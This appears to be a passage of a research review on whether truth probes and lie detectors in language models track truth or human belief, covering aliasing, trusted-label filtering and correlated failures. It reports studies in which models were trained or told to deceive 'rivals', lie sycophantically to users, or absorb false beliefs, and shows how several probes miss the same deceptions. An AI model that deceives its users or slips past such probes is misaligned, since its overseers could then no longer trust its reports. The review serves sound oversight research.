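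The experiment closest to a human misconception used short texts that the model had to sort by topic. In the prompt's worked examples, Alice answered correctly unless the text was about a company, when she gave a wrong answer because she disliked capitalism. The search found probes that differed only in their random starting weights and did well on other topics, but almost half of them gave Alice's answer on company texts. A check using five of these probes would usually have found disagreement, since the chance that all five follow Alice is about 3%. In the experiment with the film reviews, where the prompt stated her opinion outright, the probes agreed with Alice instead of splitting into two groups, so a check would have found no disagreement.

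Canavan and colleagues saw a similar effect with solutions to school mathematics problems. When they varied whether a solution agreed with the user, independently of whether it was correct, the methods they tested became less accurate. Varying the tense of the text barely affected accuracy. Agreement with the user depends on the user's opinion, and the model evidently represented it prominently.

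A stricter test would check whether a candidate labels related statements consistently, which would rule out properties like the number of letters. For example, a candidate that labels two statements true should also label the statement joining them with "and" as true. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that truth probes fitted to simple statements on Llama 3.1 8B generalized to statements joined by "and", and less well to those joined by "or".

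A feature for human belief can also pass these tests. If a person's beliefs never contradict each other, they describe a way the world could be, and in that world they are all true. A feature that labels statements according to those beliefs therefore passes every purely logical test that the truth passes. For example, someone who believes that n log n is the limit for multiplication labels "some method is faster" false and "no method is faster" true, and these labels are consistent. Real people do contradict themselves, so a strict test might catch some of their mistakes. But a mistaken belief that specialists have held for decades probably fits with their other beliefs.

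*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a task at which language models far outperform people. Five people labelled examples for this task, and their labels were perfectly consistent, but only 60% were correct on the test examples and 53.8% on the examples meant for prompting the model.

### Aliasing in a game of allies and rivals

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied aliasing in a game where the experimenter controls both labels. The prompt tells a model a secret value, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Each prompt assigns new letters to 0 and 1, and the model replies with one of these letters, so that a probe can't succeed by learning which letter comes next.

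Each trial has two labels, the true value and the value the model is supposed to report (the prescribed answer). These always match with allies and are always opposite with rivals. A probe fitted to the true value on ally trials alone is therefore identical to one fitted to the prescribed answer on those trials.

Jayabahu measured each probe's success by AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random trial where the value is 1 than to a random trial where it is 0. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every such pair the wrong way round. The two labels are opposite on rival trials, so a probe's AUROCs for the true value and the prescribed answer add up to 1 there.

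The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B, which Jayabahu trained with rewards until it gave false answers on all the rival trials in the evaluation. A probe fitted only on ally trials scored 0.006 for the true value on rival trials, averaged over three training runs, so it detected the prescribed answer almost perfectly. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that they still encoded the true value.

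The ally trials correspond to questions that people answer correctly, and the rival trials to questions they get wrong. On true/false questions, too, the human-belief label is the opposite of the true label wherever people are wrong. A candidate that passes every check on questions people answer correctly might therefore score as low as 0.006 on questions they get wrong.

Aliasing alone doesn't determine which label a probe will follow. In two other models, reward training produced a policy of always giving rivals the same answer, and probes fitted on ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the true value on rival trials. Jayabahu also instructed Llama 3.1 8B to deceive rivals, using several wordings of the instruction. For one wording, a newly fitted probe and a probe transferred from another wording were both perfect on ally trials, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on rival trials. If these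 were the two surviving candidates, the flag would fire on most rival trials. It would not fire if both candidates came from settings like the five in which reward-trained models deceived rivals almost every time, where the ally-fitted probes all scored 0.056 or less.

Fitting on both kinds of trial used about 700 examples, compared with about 350 for allies alone, and Jayabahu did not test the two with equal numbers of examples. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the extra data, although too little data would normally move a score towards 0.5, not towards 0.

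A more serious limit is that the prompt states the secret value, so the successful probe may only be reading a retained copy of the prompt. In a variant, the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. In an instructed Gemma model, the probe fitted on both kinds of trial did no better than chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated value was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was reading something the model had computed. But Jayabahu failed in three attempts to use rewards to train a model to deceive rivals on this variant, so the reversal with fully deceptive models has been shown only for stated values.

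The remedy also requires rival trials with correct labels. For truth features, that means verified questions that people get wrong.

### How trusted labels can expel the truth

Researchers usually shorten a list of candidates by testing them against trusted labels. If some of the labels reflect a misconception, a human-belief feature matches those labels better than a perfect truth feature does, just as the human simulator matches them better than the direct translator. A small share of such labels is enough to remove the truth feature from the list.

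Suppose that each label has a 5% chance of repeating a misconception and is otherwise correct, and that a filter discards any candidate that contradicts more than one label. With n labels, the chance that a perfect truth feature survives is the chance of no mislabelled question plus the chance of exactly one:

0.95ⁿ + n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹

If each label has an independent 5% chance of being wrong because of a human misconception, a feature that tracks truth perfectly has about a 74% chance (0.358 + 0.377) of disagreeing with at most one of 20 labels. With 64 labels, the chance falls to about 16%. A feature that tracks human belief shares the misconceptions, so it matches every label.

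| Trusted labels | Truth feature survives if no contradiction is allowed | Truth feature survives if one is allowed | Human-belief feature survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 74% | always |
| 64 | 3.8% | 16% | always |
| 200 | 0.004% | 0.04% | always |

Collecting more labels of the same quality makes the filter more likely to reject the truth feature, unless the filter also becomes more lenient. With 64 labels, it would have to allow six contradictions for the truth feature to survive 96% of the time. That would also let in worse candidates. One that contradicts 15% of the labels would pass about one time in seven, compared with less than one time in 2,500 if the filter allowed only one contradiction. The longer list would give people more disagreements to look into, but that is probably worth accepting if the list would otherwise lose its only candidate that is right about the misconceptions.

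Christiano and colleagues suggested several ways to clean up the labels. One is to train an AI critic to point out how a person's answer might be wrong, and to use only the answers the person stays confident in. Another is to find the few labels that most influence which reporter training produces, and to recheck or drop them. They thought these methods promising and did not regard labelling errors as the deepest obstacle. But they wrote that if training an honest reporter takes 10,000 examples, the error rate must be well below 1 in 10,000. The methods are also likely to work better on slips and popular myths than on a mistake that every available checker shares.

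Removing every doubtful label does not solve the problem either. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built datasets of simple, uncontroversial statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", to find out whether models represent truth in a unified way. The datasets suited that purpose, but people believe the true statements and disbelieve the false ones, so even a million such statements would not separate a truth feature from a human-belief feature.

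Labels can separate a truth feature from a human-belief feature on questions where people are wrong and someone has settled the answer. If a team labeled the misconceptions in the example correctly, the truth feature would always survive, and a feature that still followed the misconceptions would survive 64 labels only 16% of the time. This works well for ruling out features that follow lay belief, but it is harder to rule out features that follow expert belief, because by the time experts can supply the correct label, they believe it. Questions that experts settled after the model's training data ended are the exception, since the model's expert-belief feature would reflect the older opinion.

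*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) identifies a related problem, which is that probes meant to find what a model has learned are fitted to labels that record what people know. People can check a map to see that "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but they can't tell how the model would label the statement or whether Bissau appeared in its training data. A probe fitted to such labels may therefore reflect the labellers' choices.

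### Which human beliefs the candidates follow

Features for lay and expert belief disagree on popular myths, such as the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains, so the flag can fire on those myths. As in the multiplication example, it does not fire on errors that lay people and experts share.

For much of the twentieth century, most doctors and patients thought that stress and stomach acid caused most ulcers. Later research established that a bacterium causes many of them. A model trained on text from 1975 could have had separate features for lay and medical opinion, and both would have been wrong about ulcers in the same way. Shared errors like this are also the ones that people are least likely to find by themselves.

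A feature that tracks how probable a sentence is as a piece of text is easier to rule out than one that tracks human belief. Marks and Tegmark compared the truth of statements with the log probability that a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters gave to their text. The correlation was 0.85 for statements like "The city of Paris is in France", −0.63 for the same kind of statement with "not" added, and −0.89 for negated statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Negation reverses the correlation because the most probable way to complete "The city of Paris is not in" is still "France", which makes the statement false. A test that includes negated statements would therefore remove this kind of feature, but features for lay and expert belief would pass, because people understand the word "not".

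### When the model knows no better

A model-belief feature doesn't help if the model has also learned the misconception, as a model trained only on the literature on multiplication probably would have. Only new evidence would help, whether the model gets it through training or people get it through experiments. Finding more candidates or choosing better among them would not.

An ordinary truth probe has to classify every statement as true or false, so it may not reveal that the model lacks the answer. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad fitted separate probes for true, false and neither, using statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", as examples of "neither". Across 16 models, they found a signal for these statements that was distinct from the signals for true and false ones.

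That may help with statements the model has learned nothing about, but a misconception has support in the training text. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* describes earlier research in which fine-tuning (further training on chosen text) implanted false facts that behaved much like genuine knowledge, except that they were fragile when they contradicted basic facts about the world. A misconception that experts share seldom contradicts such basic facts, so the model would probably represent it in the same way as a fact.

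In other cases, the model has better information than people. For example, people's labels were 60% accurate on one task in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, and prompting the models with those labels failed to bring out their full ability. A better search or filter could then add a candidate that is right where people are wrong.

An intermediate possibility is that a model has useful knowledge but does not use it to judge whether a sentence is true. Burns acknowledged this possibility and compared it to MuZero, a game-playing program whose superhuman concepts have no connection to language. A search without labels also depends on the concept being prominent in the model. The *Unsupervised Elicitation* experiments showed this with a deliberately impossible task, in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method could not find this preference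 because it was unrelated to the model's concept of a good poem.

Agreement among the candidates looks the same in all three situations. To tell the situations apart, a team would need other evidence, such as whether the model can solve verified problems that people have failed to solve.

### Reasons to expect a separate feature for truth

Burns was optimistic that models represent truth, for two reasons. First, a passage that has been accurate so far will probably stay accurate, so representing whether a text is true should help a model predict the rest of it, much as representing its tone does. Second, Burns imagined giving a very capable model a series of questions that no human can answer, each followed by the correct answer, and then one more question. If the model knows the answer in any reasonable sense, its best prediction is that the next answer will be correct too. To make that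 prediction, the model has to represent which answer is true, and representing human opinion wouldn't help.

Some evidence suggests that models can keep a correct answer separate from the one they give. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". Linear probes, especially in the middle layers, usually recovered the correct answer regardless of what the model wrote. Similarly, wherever Jayabahu's ally-fitted probes gave reversed results at the final layer in the main comparison, they had scored 1.000 at some earlier layer. In both studies, however, the researchers introduced the wrong answer by training or instruction, and the model had the information it needed to answer correctly. A model that absorbed a misconception from ordinary text may have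 no correct answer for a probe to find.

Paul Christiano, replying to Burns in 2022, thought that everything depended on how simply a model represents truth. If a single direction is enough to identify it, other truth-like features should not be a big problem. A linear probe is far simpler than a procedure that calculates which answers would look true to people, and Christiano expected stricter consistency checks to rule out cruder imitations easily. Christiano thought it more likely than not that reporting the truth would be simpler than imitating the expected answers, at least for some time after models passed human level, but was less sure that a model would have simple representations of things it understood and people did not.

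The weak point in this argument is the assumption that human belief is complicated to compute. A language model already does much of the work of inferring people's opinions in order to predict what they write, so a probe doesn't have to do it from scratch. The result may be available along a direction as simple as the one for truth. Christiano and colleagues discussed this possibility in their earlier report, where they considered a reporter that reuses the predictor's model of human behaviour.

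The evidence for simple truth directions doesn't settle whether they follow truth or human belief. Marks and Tegmark found that larger models separate true from false statements along a direction that applies across topics, but they used uncontroversial statements, for which expert belief and truth coincide. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that the directions are less general than earlier work suggested. They shifted when the prompt included instructions to judge correctness, and when a statement required counting through a list of more than two items, a probe's accuracy could fall to chance even though the facts were familiar. Questions that people get wrong are often harder than this kind of counting.

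## Do probes in current models follow truth or common belief?

An experiment can show whether a probe follows truth or common belief only if it uses statements on which the two differ. Researchers have taken such statements from popular myths, the outdated science of past centuries and the opinions of fictional characters. In these tests, truth probes often follow truth if researchers fit them on suitable data. But the tests leave out the errors that matter most for a disagreement check, the mistakes today's experts are making, because nobody can list them.

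### Popular myths as a test

The best-known collection of myths is TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021. Its 817 questions are designed to elicit common misconceptions, so models that repeat them score badly. It became the standard test of whether language models reproduce human falsehoods, and increasing model size alone did not fix this problem. Current models score close to humans on a newer version with two answers per question.

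The test can detect a probe that follows lay belief but not one that follows expert belief, because experts have already corrected these myths and the answer key matches their corrections.

The wording of the answers also partly indicates which ones are correct. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) fitted a simple classifier to six features of each answer in the two-answer version, including its length and number of negative words. The classifier never saw the questions, but it told correct from incorrect answers with 68.9% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Without the count of negative words, accuracy fell to 62.5%. Negative words help because the right answer to a question about a myth is often a denial. A small language model that Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned on the answers alone reached 83%.

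Other tests, such as HaluEval QA, have the same fault. The made-up answers in HaluEval QA average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so the six features separate them almost perfectly. Namjoo and colleagues also released a cleaned subset of 476 TruthfulQA pairs, on which their classifier does little better than chance.

A candidate feature that passes a truthfulness test may therefore be tracking the wording. If a team used such a test to choose its candidates, several of them could depend on the same cue and agree for a reason unrelated to truth.

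### Beliefs from past centuries

Superseded science is a harder test than popular myths, because the experts of the time shared the mistakes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* describes an experiment with fifteen personas. Ten are historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five are types, such as a Renaissance adviser and a 1930s radio engineer. For each persona, the researchers had a language model write 120 statements in each of several categories, half about the persona's field and half about the general knowledge of the time.

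An era-believed statement is false today, but the persona would have accepted it. For the Darwin persona, an example is "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", since nineteenth-century physicists thought that light needed a medium to travel through. An era-false statement covers similar topics and is also false today, but the persona would have rejected it. Examples are invented events and errors that people had already debunked. Comparing the two categories varies only whether people of the time believed the statement, while keeping its present-day truth fixed.

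The researchers fitted an ordinary truth probe to 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the central tests on Qwen 3 8B. The probe gave these average scores, where a higher score means "more likely true":

| Category | True today? | Accepted at the time? | Average truth score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Era-true | yes | yes | +0.41 |
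| Era-believed | no | yes | −1.10 |
| Era-false | no | no | −0.97 |

The era-believed statements scored slightly below the era-false ones. If the probe followed the beliefs of the time, they would have scored about as high as the true statements. The researchers also tested truths that the persona's contemporaries rejected, such as germ theory for someone who lived before the 1850s. These scored 0.24 lower on average than truths the persona would have accepted, a gap small enough to be due to chance. This comparison is less reliable because the researchers could not match the topics precisely.

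The model's activations also encode the old opinions. A second probe, trained to tell era-believed from era-false statements, was right 95.2% of the time. The cosine between its direction and the truth probe's was −0.003, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. That is as close to zero as one would expect from two directions chosen at random.

Past belief can therefore be separated from present truth inside such a model. If the surviving candidates included one feature for truth and another for the opinions of 1882, they would disagree about the aether, which would trigger the flag.

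These results don't show that a probe would separate truth from the mistakes people make today. The instructions for writing era-believed statements asked for claims that are "Objectively FALSE by modern scientific/historical consensus", so every label records what present-day experts think. A feature for present-day expert belief would therefore produce much the same table as a feature for truth.

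Past mistakes are also easier for a probe to label false because the training text includes corrections. A model was trained on nineteenth-century accounts of the aether and also on a century of textbooks that reject them. No such corrections exist yet for a mistake that experts still make. A closer parallel would be to train a model only on text written before 1883 and check whether any probe of its activations labels the aether statement false.

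The near-zero cosine also doesn't rule out a human-belief feature that lies close to the truth direction. The second probe was trained only on false statements, so it could not learn anything about truth, and its direction is not a human-belief feature. A feature for Darwin's beliefs would have to label both "Species change through natural selection" and the claim about the aether true. In the simplest case, it would combine equal parts of the truth direction and the second probe's direction, which records people's mistakes and is nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. Its cosine with the truth direction would then be 1/√2, or about 0.71.

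### When training changes what a probe reads as true

The persona experiment then had the models play these characters. When instructed to be Darwin, Llama identified itself as Darwin every time. After fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers, it and the other fine-tuned personas identified as their characters 98.4% of the time. Fine-tuning barely changed the truth probe's scores for era-believed falsehoods, raising them by 0.05 on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. When the researchers replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the fine-tuned Llama models stood by only 14.2% of era-believed falsehoods, compared with 64.9% of era-true claims.

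An instruction to play a character lowered the probe's scores for every category of statement, but at one layer it lowered them by 0.91 for era-believed statements and by 1.88 for era-false ones. Part of this difference did not depend on the particular character, since the gap between the two categories was 0.88 after 32 questions and answers about the persona's life, 0.67 after the same amount of material about other personas, and 0.33 after neutral facts. During role-play, a truth probe seems to pick up some of the period's opinions as well as the truth.

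Heavier training had larger effects. One method trains a model on a description of a character's worldview and then on the character's reflections about itself. Llama models trained this way stood by claims believed in the character's era 62% of the time, and their probe scores for these claims rose by 0.124. They also denied modern facts far more often than the original model did. The largest shift came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly across many subjects. In Llama, probe scores rose by 0.28 for false statements that denied atrocities or praised the people behind them. The truth direction also changed, and a newly fitted probe had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 with the original.

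*Believe It or Not* (2025), the earlier work on implanting false facts, found similar results. Truth probes gave the implanted falsehoods high scores in multiple-choice questions and more moderate scores in chat. The chat result is doubtful, because the probes also gave these falsehoods high scores in the untouched model and may work less well on that format. In a more informative test, the researchers told the models that fine-tuning had given them false beliefs. This lowered probe scores substantially for falsehoods from the prompt, and less for those from training.

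A truth probe would probably label a misconception true if the training text repeats it, because such a misconception is more like these trained-in falsehoods than like Darwin's opinions in a role-play.

### Lie detectors that fail together

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether existing probes follow the truth or the beliefs of the character a model is playing. They wrote short prompts for fifteen characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a phrenologist and a loyal citizen of Orwell's *1984*. Three models, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, answered about a hundred yes/no questions per character, once in character and once as a plain assistant. This gave 8,916 answers, half of them true and half false.

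Before testing the probes, they sampled five plain-assistant answers to each question and discarded the question if the model did not know the accepted answer. This suited their purpose of finding out whether a probe recovers something the model knows but contradicts in character. But the test could not reveal a shared error, because the model's own answer matches the accepted answer on every remaining question. A feature for present-day expert belief would therefore score as well as a feature for truth.

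The results still show how probes built in quite different ways can fail on the same questions. In the first test, each answer appeared under the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the prompt. The second test put the true and the false answer under the same character's prompt. In the third test, the prompt described someone who privately believed something false (Nora thinks that 7 × 6 = 13), and the probe had to rank the right answer above Nora's. The last test set truth against obedience. The prompt was to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers were "(13)", which is right but in the wrong format, and "[11]", which is wrong but in the right format.

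The table gives the AUROC for Llama, the chance that a probe ranks a true answer above a false one.

| What researchers fitted the probe on | Own prompts | Same character prompt | Nora's belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
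| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
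| Facts plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every probe in the first eight rows tends to score the obedient wrong answer above the disobedient right one, and most do so nearly always. A team that used these eight as its candidates would have seen little disagreement on such questions. AUROC doesn't show which answers each probe got wrong, so the table isn't enough to calculate the silent-error rate, but that rate must have been high.

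Only the "Are you being deceptive?" probe avoided the others' mistake on the obedience test. But it scored 0.196 with each answer under its own prompt, so any check against trusted labels would have led a team to discard it or reverse its output. Reversing it would have raised that score to 0.804 but lowered its obedience test score to 0.044, so it would have made the same mistake as the others.

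Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe, shown in the last row, on ordinary facts plus examples in which the prompt orders a wrong answer, so that truth and obedience conflict in the training data. This works much as Jayabahu's rival trials did. But even passing the tests for known problems doesn't guarantee that a probe follows truth. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the tests for Nora's belief, obedience and the probability of an answer, but only 0.171 when both answers appeared under the same character's prompt. Some other property, which nobody has identified, caused this failure.

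### One truth direction or many?

Burns expected a search to find only a few truth-like features. Recent work on the geometry of truth directions suggests that it could find far more, and that most of them would be nearly identical.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, collected statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe fitted to any one kind worked well on the others. But these probes were hardly better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) at detecting sycophantic lying, in which the model changed its answer to match a user who claimed, for example, to hold a doctorate in mathematics. A probe fitted to all the domains together worked well everywhere, including on sycophancy.

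To count these general directions, Ying and colleagues fitted a probe to all the domains, erased its direction from the activations, fitted another to what remained, and repeated this. The first five directions, all perpendicular to one another, separated true from false with high accuracy in every domain. The researchers then extracted directions that worked in only some domains, with three for one group of domains, six for a smaller group, and four for each single domain. Counting only the five kinds of statement, that makes 34 directions. Choosing among them takes slightly more than five bits, while Burns expected one to three. A test on varied questions would remove the directions that work in a single domain, but the five general ones would pass.

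Candidates with perpendicular directions can still give the same labels. If two candidates are each wrong on 5% of questions, they disagree on at most 10%, whatever the angle between them. A search that keeps erasing directions can therefore produce a long list of candidates that are wrong on similar sets of questions. Burns suggested looking for features uncorrelated with those already found. If that means that the labels must be uncorrelated, the rule is too strict. A model-belief feature gives the same labels as a human-belief feature on questions that people answer correctly, so a search that had already found the human-belief feature would reject the model-belief feature.

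*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* shows how easily the number of candidate truth features grows. Probes fitted to statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" labelled negated statements backwards in layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B but correctly in the middle layers. For simple facts, adding "Is the following correct?" to the prompt made the probe's direction almost perpendicular to the one fitted without it. With the model's 32 layers and the paper's five prompt wordings, one dataset could yield 160 candidates. But probes fitted with different versions of the instruction were closely aligned, so rewording it added little variety.

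Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic about general truth directions in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They fitted probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven sets of questions covering trivia, biology, arithmetic and other subjects. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. When they forced the probes to use as few activations as possible, probes for different subjects relied on mostly different ones. A probe fitted to six sets did much worse on the seventh than a probe fitted to that set, and no weighted combination of the other six probes' directions made up the difference.

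Ying and colleagues object that the ordinary cosine is a poor guide to how well probes transfer between domains. Activations in their data vary along fewer than a hundred of the 8,192 dimensions, and differences between probes in the remaining dimensions hardly affect their outputs. A cosine that gives more weight to the dimensions that vary explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. For the same reason, the cosine of −0.003 in the persona experiment is weaker evidence than the average scores, which measure how the truth probe responds to era-believed statements.

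Despite this objection, the drop in accuracy that Azizian and colleagues found on the seventh set remains. Both results can hold if a general direction exists but a probe finds it reliably only when its training data include every domain that matters. Ying and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about lie detection, warning that even a detector trained on very diverse data may miss a new kind of lie. For a truth feature, the missing domain is the questions that everyone gets wrong, which no team can include in advance.

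More capable models seem to have a more unified truth direction. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, researchers fitted probes to positive statements on six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, but worked on four in Llama 3.1 8B and on all six in the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which studies fourteen small models from six families, starts from evidence that truth takes up more than one direction, since probes fitted to positive statements fail on negated ones. If the trend towards a single direction continues in stronger models, the candidates a search finds will probably agree more often, whether or not they are right.

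*Probing the Geometry of Truth* argues that truth probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts, rather than truth in the strict sense, because language models learn mainly by imitating human text. The paper presents this as a limitation and does not test it. It also leaves open what a probe does when belief and fact differ.

One of their experiments suggests that a probe often labels a model's own mistakes as true. They sampled twenty answers per trivia question from Llama 3.1 8B, and 55.3% were correct. The probe labelled 80.3% of all answers true, and 64.1% of those were correct. It therefore labelled about 93% of the correct answers and about 65% of the wrong ones as true.

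### A method that outperformed its human labellers

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports a label-free method that did better than people, which should not happen if probes could only recover accepted human belief. The task was to say which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the man wrote. Five people's labels were only 60% correct. The method, internal coherence maximization, reached 79.7%, almost the same as the 80.5% the researchers got with correct labels.

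The method doesn't fit a probe to activations. It searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another, as follows:

1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another example, show the model all the labelled ones, and take the label it finds most probable.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try the consistent combinations and keep the best. For example, two different answers to a question can't both be true.
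4. Keep the change if it raises the overall score. If it lowers the score, keep it only with some probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.

The score is:

U = α × (sum of the log probabilities of the labels) − (number of contradictions)

Here the model assigns each label a probability after seeing all the other labels, and α sets the weight of predictability relative to consistency. Random labels score badly because the other examples don't help the model predict them. Labels that follow a concept the model has learned, such as the author's gender, score well. The researchers then use the finished labels to prompt or fine-tune the model.

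Suppose a disagreement check compared this method with a feature for the labellers' opinions. The method is wrong on about 20% of pairs and the feature on 40%, so the silent-error rate could be anywhere from 0 to 20%. If their mistakes were independent, it would be about 8%. The check would flag many of the labellers' mistakes because the method does not follow their judgement and is right more often.

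The method also did well on TruthfulQA, where it reached 90.9% accuracy with Llama 3 70B, against 92.0% with correct labels. Contrast-consistent search reached 63.0%, even with the best layer and the better assignment of true and false. TruthfulQA is a more direct test of belief against truth, because popular misconceptions also form a coherent set of labels, and the method did not settle on them. But the wording of the answers may have helped it, and Llama may have seen the questions and answers in training, which the researchers couldn't check. Agreement with TruthfulQA's answer key also can't distinguish truth from expert belief.

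The blog result avoids that last problem, because the right answer comes from what the bloggers reported about themselves, not from an expert's opinion. It is also a favourable case because many people who write online mention their gender, so a model can learn from its training text how men and women tend to write, even if five labellers can't tell them apart. The text contains the evidence, and the model has used more of it than the labellers have. The literature on multiplication contained no such evidence against the experts' supposed limit.

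The method's labels also seem to carry the model's own mistakes. The model did worse when the researchers replaced them with equally accurate labels that had random errors. They suspect the original labels fit the model's understanding of the task better. If the model has learned a misconception, the answer that repeats it will also be the coherent one.

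## Does building candidates differently make their errors differ?

Internal coherence maximization and linear probing are very different procedures, and probes fitted to different layers or datasets can have nearly perpendicular directions. Someone assembling candidates for a disagreement check could easily infer from these differences that the candidates will make different mistakes. Software engineers made a similar assumption decades ago, and some of them later tested it by counting the mistakes.

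Their method was N-version programming, in which several programmers independently write a program from the same specification. A computer then runs all N versions on each input and takes the majority's output. Some systems used a rule much closer to a disagreement flag. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected when their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Around Gothenburg, railway signals turned red if two programs gave different results. Some engineers also proposed testing software by running two versions on many inputs and assuming that the output was correct whenever they agreed, so that nobody would have to work out the correct outputs.

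N-version programming relies on separately written programs seldom failing together. Interest in the method has revived now that language models can write programs cheaply, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The best-known test of the assumption was done long before this revival.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students could use any reference book but could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test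 cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the outputs with those of a program already tested on several million cases.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave correct results on 99% of the cases. If they had failed independently, we would expect two or more to fail together on about 126 of the million cases, given their individual failure rates. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many. Two programs failed on 551 of these cases, three failed on 343, and eight failed on two cases.

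Some pairs failed together much more often than the average pair. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 cases, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. Independent programs with the same failure rates would have failed together less than once on average. Working at different universities evidently gave no protection against shared faults, and all those in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both.

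The researchers found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but rounding makes it give wrong answers in borderline cases. More than one student, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be either 0 or 180 degrees. The same mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and whenever the second program failed, so did the first.

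Knight and Leveson offered two explanations for the shared failures. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody, which fits the students' reports of what had given them trouble. Or programmers may make many different mistakes, and compilers and testing catch the unusual ones but miss those that come from common misconceptions. The second explanation is worrying because the search for truth features includes a similar filter. Consistency tests and checks against trusted labels remove candidates with unusual mistakes, so the remaining candidates could have a larger share of their errors in common than the original list did.

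The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs. They also noted that the program by their most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Some advocates of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it. A later review, *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), concluded that running several versions is more reliable than running one, but that the versions can't be assumed to fail independently and the size of the gain is hard to assess.

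### Why separate work produces shared failures

The students worked independently, and yet their programs did not fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown how both can be true. Imagine everyone who might write the program, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose program would fail on input x. This is the difficulty of the input. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on x is θ(x) × θ(x). To get the chance that both fail on a random input, average this over all inputs:

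P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the probability that both versions would fail if their failures were independent. The variance can't be negative, so the actual probability is at least that high, and it is higher whenever some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the condition is chosen at random, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent.

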